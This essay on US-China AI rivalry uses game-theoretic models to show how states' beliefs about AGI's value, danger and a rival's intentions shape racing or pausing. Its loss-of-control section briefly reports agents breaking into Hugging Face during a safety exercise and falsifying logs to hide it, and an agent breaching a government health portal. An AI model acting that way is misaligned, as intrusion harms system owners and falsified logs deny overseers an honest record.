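# International AI cooperation and how a rival state's view of AGI affects it

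## What an AI agreement between rivals is and why beliefs about AGI matter

In an AI agreement between rivals, states that compete over artificial intelligence accept some duty to each other about how they build it, use it or report its failures. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. Both governments have an interest in preventing an AI system from acting on its own, because it could launch a cyberattack, disable critical infrastructure or start a crisis that neither government wanted. But they also compete hard, and although they agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents, VOA reported that President Trump made clear he did not want to share the American lead.

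Two governments can both fear an accident and still rationally race towards the technology that might cause it. Each acts on how much it thinks advanced AI is worth and on what it believes the other side thinks. A government that would gladly hold back if its rival were cautious may press on if it thinks the rival is reckless.

Agreements differ in how much they require of the parties. A warning arrangement obliges each government to tell the other about serious accidents or attacks, such as an autonomous AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. A limit on use lets both governments build any system but bans certain applications, such as letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. A limit on development restricts what they may build, perhaps through a moratorium on the most advanced systems. A joint institution carries out or supervises some of the work for all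 parties, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are stricter. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance on a par with the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Many writers expect it to follow AGI, possibly fast, because AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China is not necessarily about superintelligence.

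First-mover advantage is how much more a state gains by reaching AGI before its rival than by reaching it second. This advantage can be small even if AGI is worth a great deal. If the second state has the same tools eight months later and can still use them, both states get most of the benefit.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. The system need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about an AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources that humans need. Smaller failures have already happened. In 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA.

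### Who can build frontier systems

Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and very few countries have much of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, its running collection of estimates, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer. Smuggling makes up part of China's shortfall, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of the country's compute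 at the end of 2025.

The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this because independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

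Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), however, reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. This does not necessarily contradict a lead of several months, since a small difference in scores can represent that much work. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at front-end coding and prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable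 American models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses estimates by IFP, an American think tank, to explain how Chinese labs stay close to American ones with far less compute. The top US labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that gap by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The evidence for that share is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Release dates probably also make Chinese labs look closer than they are, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

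Most of these estimates put the lag at six to nine months, which is short enough to keep both sides anxious. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, concluded from it that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. No third country is near either of them, although others supply things that both need. For example, one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips inside American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Any agreement between governments would also have to cover the companies that build the AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China.

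### Payoff tables and the two games

Game theorists describe a situation like this with a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. Suppose that states A and B can each race, developing at full speed with less care, or pause, holding back for safety. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates a nuclear build-up with the payoffs used in the middle column below. A state loses one unit by building, and a state that builds alone takes two units from its rival. The right-hand column adds the risk of an accident. If either state races, both have an expected loss of two further units, no matter whose system fails.

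| Choices | Payoffs to A and B without accident risk | Payoffs to A and B with accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A races, B pauses | +1 and −2 | −1 and −4 |
| A pauses, B races | −2 and +1 | −4 and −1 |
| Both race | −1 and −1 | −3 and −3 |

Without accident risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets +1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by pausing. B reasons the same way, so both race and get −1, though both would prefer the 0 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help because each side gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs.

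Accident risk turns the same contest into a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone. If B is certain to pause, A now prefers to pause too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it gets −3 instead of −4. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and both sides prefer the pause. Neither side has to be forced to keep an agreement to pause, but each needs assurance that the other will keep it. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks the chance of B racing is below one half. The next section derives such thresholds in general.

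We can now explain why the two frightened governments might still race. Suppose A and B both believe the payoffs in the right-hand column, but each thinks the other ignores accidents and believes those in the middle column. Each then expects the other to race no matter what, so it races too. Both end up with −3 when they could have had 0, entirely because each was wrong about the other's beliefs.

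Researchers disagree about which game best describes the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their term for the stag hunt.

In practice, a rival's choices are not as clear as they appear in a payoff table. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and provoke a response. AI is prone to this because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down safely. Export controls on chips serve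 that purpose. But a planner in Beijing could easily see them as a bid for dominance and invest heavily in Chinese chips, which a planner in Washington could then take as proof that China is racing.

### Four separate beliefs

Arguments for racing tend to combine four beliefs: that AGI is near, that building it first is decisive, that it is dangerous, and that the rival is racing. A state can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and each affects its decision differently. The date of AGI determines whether states face this contest now or in a generation. First-mover advantage determines what a state gains by racing alone and what the other loses, while the danger of AGI determines how much harm an accident would do. A government's belief about its rival determines which of the rival's choices it prepares for.

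A government can believe that AGI is near without believing that it will change the balance of power. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. A government could accept even the earliest of these dates and still regard AGI as something like electricity. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity.

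In a post, the commentator Hunter Ash bluntly states the belief that building AGI first is decisive: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." One serious argument for this belief is that superintelligence could make an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. But even a government that agrees with Ash that the winner takes all would build universities and chip plants at an ordinary pace if it expected AGI in the 2060s, trusted its engineers to control it and saw no rival trying to build it.

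The dangers of AI matter even to states that are not competing to build AGI. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government with that experience has reason to fear what far more capable systems might do, regardless of when it expects AGI, how much it values getting there first, or whether a rival is racing.

A Chinese official who reads Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a White House plan titled "Winning the Race" can conclude both that the Americans are racing and that their goal is illusory. China's national programmes would fit that view, since they aim, according to congressional testimony by Chan, to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare and government services. American beliefs about China also depend on more than the evidence. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how the conviction that China is catching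 up persists in Washington although evaluations keep placing Chinese models behind. Even if China were catching up, that would not show an intent to race, because a country can close a gap in capability by copying cheaply, with no plan to reach AGI first.

Even people who agree on several of these beliefs can want opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would be both decisive and dangerous, and concluded that the United States should race to gain a lead it could use to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but conclude that a race would risk loss of control and war between great powers, and that cooperation is therefore the better choice for the United States too. A government's belief in AGI is therefore very weak evidence of whether it would sign an agreement.

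## How beliefs about AGI's value and danger set a state's incentives

Several formal models calculate how much a state must value AGI to race for it, and how much it must fear AGI to hold back. They unrealistically treat each state as a single calculating player, but we can use them to examine which belief would have to change, and by how much, before a rival behaved differently.

### The simplest model

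In a simple model of two rival states, V is what a state gains if it builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, D is what it loses in a catastrophe, and q is the probability that the first state to build superintelligence causes one. If neither state builds it, both get 0.

Suppose the rival pauses. A state that also pauses gets 0. If it builds alone, it gains V with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so it can expect (1 − q)V − qD. Pausing is better when that sum is negative, which happens when

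q > V / (V + D)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a state should pause alongside its rival once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. That threshold falls to 1% if the catastrophe would be ninety-nine times as bad, and rises to 50% if it would be only as bad as winning would be good.

If the rival builds, pausing no longer prevents a catastrophe, because the rival may cause one by itself. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first and the risk is still q. Building therefore adds no danger and gives the state a chance of winning, so it builds however large D is. The game is a stag hunt above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

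The threshold does not include the cost of losing to the rival, L, so the fear of coming second cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the higher L is, the more confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If the rival pauses, a state gains qD − (1 − q)V by also pausing. If the rival builds, the state loses ½(1 − q)(V + L) by pausing. It should pause only if it thinks the probability that the rival will build is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

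If D = 9V and L = V, a state facing a 20% risk should pause as long as it puts the chance of its rival building below 56%. At a 12% risk, just past the threshold, that limit falls to 19%, so the state must be at least 81% sure that its rival won't build. Greater fear of losing also lowers the limit. If L is three times V, the limit at a 20% risk drops from 56% to 38%.

### Adding a lead and a smaller prize

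The simplest model gives both states the same chance of coming first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, let one state lead and let second place be worth something. Their preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The model has four main quantities:

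- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other in computing power, research and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the part that luck plays. When σ is near 0, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

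A state that wins safely gets 1, and if its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Each state also chooses a safety level, s. Pausing means s = 1 and no risk. Racing means s = 0.85, which speeds a state up as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would but creates a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. "Pause" has a narrower meaning here than in the simplest model, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely.

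With σ at 0.1, two equal states that both pause each win half the time, while a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. With W = 1 and C = 1, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing alone is worth an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 if the state wins and nothing if its rival does, or 0.57 overall, so the state races. With C = 3, the average value of a win falls to 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 and racing alone is worth 0.33, so pausing is better.

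A state switches between pausing and racing at the value of C where the two choices have equal payoffs. The leader and the follower each have one such threshold if the rival pauses and another if it races. In the table, b = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 in this example. The leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the follower's is 1 − p.

| State | Pauses against a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds |
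|---|---|---|
| Leader | W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^b − 1)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Follower | W(1 − e^(−b))p/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^b − 1)p/(1 − s) − 1 |

At parity, p is one half and both states have the same thresholds. With W = 1, a state pauses against a pausing rival if C exceeds 1.59, and against a racing rival only if C exceeds 8.86. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone cuts the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while lowering the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

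If second place is nearly as good as first, the thresholds fall sharply, to −0.22 and 1.96 with W = 0.3. The negative threshold means that a state would join a pause even if a catastrophe did no damage beyond wasting the prize, because a 15% chance of wasting it outweighs the small benefit of coming first. Greater uncertainty about the technology also favours a pause. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers the thresholds at parity from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then does less to raise a state's chance of winning.

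Roussel and colleagues name four situations. In "Preemption", at least one state would race even if the other paused, so both race. "Trust" is a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause without needing assurance from each other. In "Subversion", the leader fears a catastrophe so much that it pauses anyway, and the follower uses the opportunity to race past it. For two equal states with W = 1, Preemption occurs when C is below 1.59, Trust when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony when C is above 8.86.

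### When the rival holds different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C and leave differing beliefs to future work. However, each threshold uses only the deciding state's own values of W and C, so their formulas still apply when the two states disagree. The results below apply those formulas to four possible rivals at parity, with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1 as before. These are new calculations, not findings from the preprint.

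| Rival's W | Rival's C | If the other state pauses | If the other state races | Kind of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Races | Races | Races regardless |
| 1 | 3 | Pauses | Races | Pauses only if the other does |
| 0.3 | 1 | Pauses | Races | Pauses only if the other does |
| 0.3 | 3 | Pauses | Pauses | Pauses regardless |

The two rivals in the middle rows would behave alike for different reasons. One believes that the winner takes all but is very afraid of a catastrophe, while the other is less afraid but sees little benefit in coming first. They could hold a stable pause with each other, so two governments could agree to slow down even if they disagree about AGI's value and danger.

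The two rivals would differ in how much suspicion it takes for them to abandon the pause. The rival with W = 1 and C = 3 keeps pausing only while it thinks the chance that the other side is racing is below 52%. For the rival with W = 0.3 and C = 1, the limit is 85%, because it loses little if the other side gets ahead. With these numbers, a state that doubts the value of being first is a more reliable partner than one that fears losing control.

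If a state that would pause whatever its rival does faces a state with W = 1 and C = 1, it will pause while the other races. Roussel and colleagues find this outcome only where one state has a lead, but differing beliefs can produce it even when neither state leads.

The model expresses C in units of a safe win, so if two governments fear exactly the same disaster but one expects half as much benefit from superintelligence, that government's C is twice as high. Doubts about the value of AGI would then make a state more willing to pause. But a government that doubts AGI will ever be powerful also has little reason to fear losing control of it, so its C could be high or low. To judge how high a sceptical government's C is, we would need to know whether it doubts the benefits, the dangers or the technology itself.

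### Why the follower has the harder choice

A small lead separates the two states' incentives sharply. Suppose one state leads by 0.1, or two-thirds of the speed that a state gains by racing. If both pause, the leader wins 73% of the time. Racing alone would raise that to 92%, a gain of 19 percentage points. The follower would go from 27% to 62%, a gain of 35 points, and would become the favourite. Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, give these thresholds for C:

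| Gap | Leader, rival pauses | Leader, rival races | Follower, rival pauses | Follower, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

At a gap of 0.1, the leader joins a pause if C exceeds 0.39, but the follower joins only if C exceeds 2.79. If both states put C at 2, the leader would want a joint pause, but the follower would break it. The leader would then race too, because it would pause while the follower races only if C exceeded 4.31. At a gap of 0.2 and the same C, the leader pauses even while the follower races. This outcome, called Subversion, becomes possible once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

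A leading state that calls for a pause may therefore be sincere and still ask for more than it gives. Nobody knows how many months of progress correspond to a gap of 0.1, so we can't use the numbers to work out how long a lead has to be in practice.

The follower's beliefs can matter more than its position. If it believes W is 0.3 rather than 1, a follower at a gap of 0.1 joins a pause when C exceeds 0.14. This threshold is lower than that of either of two equal states that think the winner takes all.

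The thresholds also show only which choice is better, not by how much, and sometimes the difference is tiny. At a gap of 0.5, the follower wins less than 1% of the time if both pause and about 3% if it races alone. Its threshold is still high, but a modest reward could change its choice because so little is at stake. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a trade of this kind, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological supremacy is very valuable, it works only for a certain range of gaps. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that even without a pact, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

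### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Despite its title, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a model that can produce either game. Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose k. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the other develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half.

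When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x. The extra expected reward is (½ − x)(A − B), and the extra cost is k. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(½ − x)(A − B) > k

and a coordination game of the stag-hunt type if k is larger. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place 5, and x is 0.2, the extra reward is 1.5. A shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 2 gives a stag hunt.

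So the disagreement over which game describes AI is mostly about the size of k and the value of first place. Katzke and Futerman see a stag hunt because their fears of war and loss of control amount to a high k. People who see a prisoner's dilemma think k is lower, or that first place is worth far more. The formulas allow either answer, and nobody has good measurements of either quantity.

Some people in the public dispute also confuse pausing alone with pausing together. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Holding back against a rival that is certain to race loses in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so the warning does not help us decide which game applies. It is a good reason to make a pause conditional on the other side's behaviour.

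In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country never pauses if its rival accelerates, because the harm k falls on everyone as soon as one country accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's level of safety matters, so a careful state can still reduce the danger by sometimes winning. This choice of assumption determines whether a model can contain a state that pauses regardless of what its rival does. The choice should depend on the danger a government has in mind. If the danger is a single uncontrolled system, the winner's care matters most, whereas the risk of a war that breaks out because both sides are rushing depends on everyone's behaviour.

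The RAND model also assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the benefits and risks alike. If they did not, a low estimate of k in one country would be enough to cause a race, because that country would accelerate whatever its rival did and the rival would follow. Conversely, a country that expects to copy its rival cheaply can have reason to stay at the baseline pace. Abraham and colleagues list this second-mover advantage among the complications they leave out, but their payoffs imply that if B exceeds A, a country does better at the baseline pace whatever its rival does.

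#### What changes when the choice repeats

Governments can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. This version therefore accounts for when AGI arrives, which the single-round game did not.

In the simpler version, each country chooses one pace permanently. Let g be the net gain from accelerating alone if AGI arrives, (½ − x)(A − B) − k, and let h be how much more a country earns per round by keeping to the baseline than by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable when g is smaller than h. If the chance is 10%, g only has to be smaller than 9h, because countries collect ordinary returns for much longer.

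A distant AGI therefore makes cooperation easier only if careful development of ordinary AI pays better than rushing it. If a country can earn more by accelerating, h is negative, and a long wait for AGI gives it more time to collect those earnings. Then even a country that fears AGI enough to prefer a joint pause could start racing for the next few years' profits.

In the other version, each country can respond to what the other has done. Both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate forever. This threat can sustain a pause if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual caution brings higher ordinary returns than mutual acceleration. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat fails if both countries know which round is the last. Neither can punish a betrayal in that round, so both accelerate then, which removes the reason to be careful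 in the round before, and so on back to the start. The threat also depends on each country noticing when the other accelerates.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In his basic game, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. In his model, repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Abraham and colleagues disagree with Root about whether time helps, but in both models a larger shared danger makes cooperation easier.

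### What knowledge of a rival's progress does

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the race can become more dangerous when each side can see how far the other has got. Each team in the model has some ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety. Enmity in this model is the harm a team suffers from a rival's success, and it works like the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model.

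Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Case | Neither knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. That is an extreme kind of ignorance, but "Racing to the Precipice" describes AI research in 2013 as close to it, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Once teams know their own ability, the weak ones take risks. If they also know each other's ability, the danger comes from close races, because the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. More competitors increase the danger in most cases. With μ = 1, full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of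 disaster from 50% to 80%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, which makes the warning about information much weaker. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Between hostile states, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if the race is very decisive, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but safer if it is less decisive. In a less decisive race, a state that can see it is far behind stops cutting corners, and close rivals have less reason to cut them because doing so would hardly improve their chances.

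The missile race of the 1950s fits this account. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He hoped to convince the Americans that they were hopelessly behind, but he offered no proof, and they built faster. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet weakness might have prevented the build-up. In the satellite race, public information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private).

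If AI resembles Sputnik, the present situation is worrying, because the two sides are only months apart and can study each other's released models. How worrying depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it disagrees, but they leave that possibility to future research. This is the same trap as between the two frightened governments described earlier, except that the mistake here is about the value of winning instead of the danger.

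A state's attitude to disaster similarly affects how its rival behaves. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, based on studies of military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's weaker precautions. The same reasoning applies to any state whose rival is less worried about disaster, whether or not regime type is the cause.

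*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), contains conflicting views on openness and speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a fast and transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competition already pushes developers to neglect safety and the consequences of that neglect will grow. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support Kreps on transparency if progress is uncertain and a small lead does not decide the race, but they support Brundage if a small lead is enough to win.

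### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the value of C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but it does not show whether any leader thinks a catastrophe would be one, three or nine times as bad as winning would be good, and the model gives different results for each. Most of the evidence also comes from Western countries, so we can infer little from it about the Chinese government's C.

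The 15% risk from racing is another guess. Roussel and colleagues picked it as a middle figure from expert surveys. Typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, while the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in an older survey. A leader might believe any of these figures. If a state at parity with W = 1 thinks racing carries a 5% risk but brings the same speed, the C it needs to join a pause rises from 1.59 to 6.77. At a 30% risk, it needs only 0.29. A seemingly modest disagreement among experts can therefore determine whether a state would cooperate.

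A state also does not have a single set of beliefs. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration also plays a game against the opposition party, with elections every four years, and may choose what helps it in the short term. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that generals, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and politicians within one government can judge the same uncertainty differently. A foreign observer who hears a scientist warn about loss of control learns something about that scientist's C, but the people who approve budgets may not share the scientist's view, and they may change after the next election.

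Most of the models also give states only two choices, but a frightened state has others. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack a rival's AGI project because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. The race might also continue after one state succeeds. If the loser can still build its own superintelligence, the danger remains even if the winner is careful, and the loser's beliefs still matter.

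The last omission matters particularly for a rival that expects little from AGI. In all these models, the only downside of a pause is the delay or the lost chance of winning, but a real agreement would need inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, argue that checking AI would expose military and economic secrets because its civilian and military uses are so closely linked. A government has to weigh that exposure against what it thinks the agreement is worth.

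The rival with W = 0.3 and C = 1 values a joint pause at 0.85 and a joint race at 0.57, so it should accept inspections as long as they harm it by no more than 0.28. But these numbers are fractions of what the rival thinks a safe win is worth. If inspections would harm both countries equally, a government with high hopes for superintelligence might put the harm at 0.05 of a safe win. A rival that expects only a tenth as much from the technology would put the same harm at 0.5 of its own safe win and refuse, even though it would happily pause. The first government could not tell this refusal from a plan to race.

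## What Beijing and Washington appear to believe about AGI

No government publishes its values for W and C. A rival has to infer them from what officials say, what the state pays for, how it uses its chips, what it keeps secret and what its companies announce. All of these can mislead. Officials can say things they don't believe, and a big budget for chips could be meant for AGI, better missiles or more productive factories. A sensible test is to work out what a government would do if it believed that AGI was near and that coming first was decisive, then check whether it is doing those things.

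By this test, the Chinese government does not appear to be racing to AGI, although several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build it. Chinese officials have become more worried about loss of control since 2024, but they have not concluded that China should slow down. American companies are racing. The US government often talks as if it were racing too, but then acts in ways that don't match what it says.

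### Two readings of one speech

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that Chinese leaders care much less about AGI than about spreading AI through the economy. It quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which included the instruction to "maintain an application-oriented approach", and Xi's remarks on industry, data and markets. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, treats the same session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Its evidence is Xi's call to 占领先机、赢得优势 ("seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage") and his demand for advances in basic theory. Xi did say all of these things, but he did not mention AGI in any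 of the passages that either paper quotes.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, agrees with Rinehart that the Chinese government puts long-term development first, and adds that American companies are the ones racing to AGI. This reading is based mainly on "AI Plus" (人工智能+), a programme to put AI into manufacturing, public services and other sectors. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidelines for it in August 2025. Rinehart also cites an account that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature regarded AGI as a distant goal.

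The Jamestown Foundation argues that adoption and AGI are complementary goals for China. Wide use of AI brings revenue and political support, while frontier research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off. This is a fair point, and it means that evidence of adoption cannot refute the claim that China is pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation says AGI began as a research aim in the 2017 national AI plan, moved into local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, and had become part of national industrial policy by 2025. But it often finds AGI in documents that don't name it. It describes a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and it counts the agents and general models in the AI Plus guidelines as "applied AGI". This standard is too broad, because it would count almost any government that promotes chatbots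 as pursuing AGI.

### What 通用人工智能 means

Part of the dispute is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", with 通用, which can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can refer to a machine that matches the human mind, or to software that does many tasks instead of one. The industry ministry clearly used 通用 in the second sense in June 2025, when it told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 ("general large models") and 行业专用大模型 ("industry-specific large models").

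William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), consider the ambiguity a myth. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

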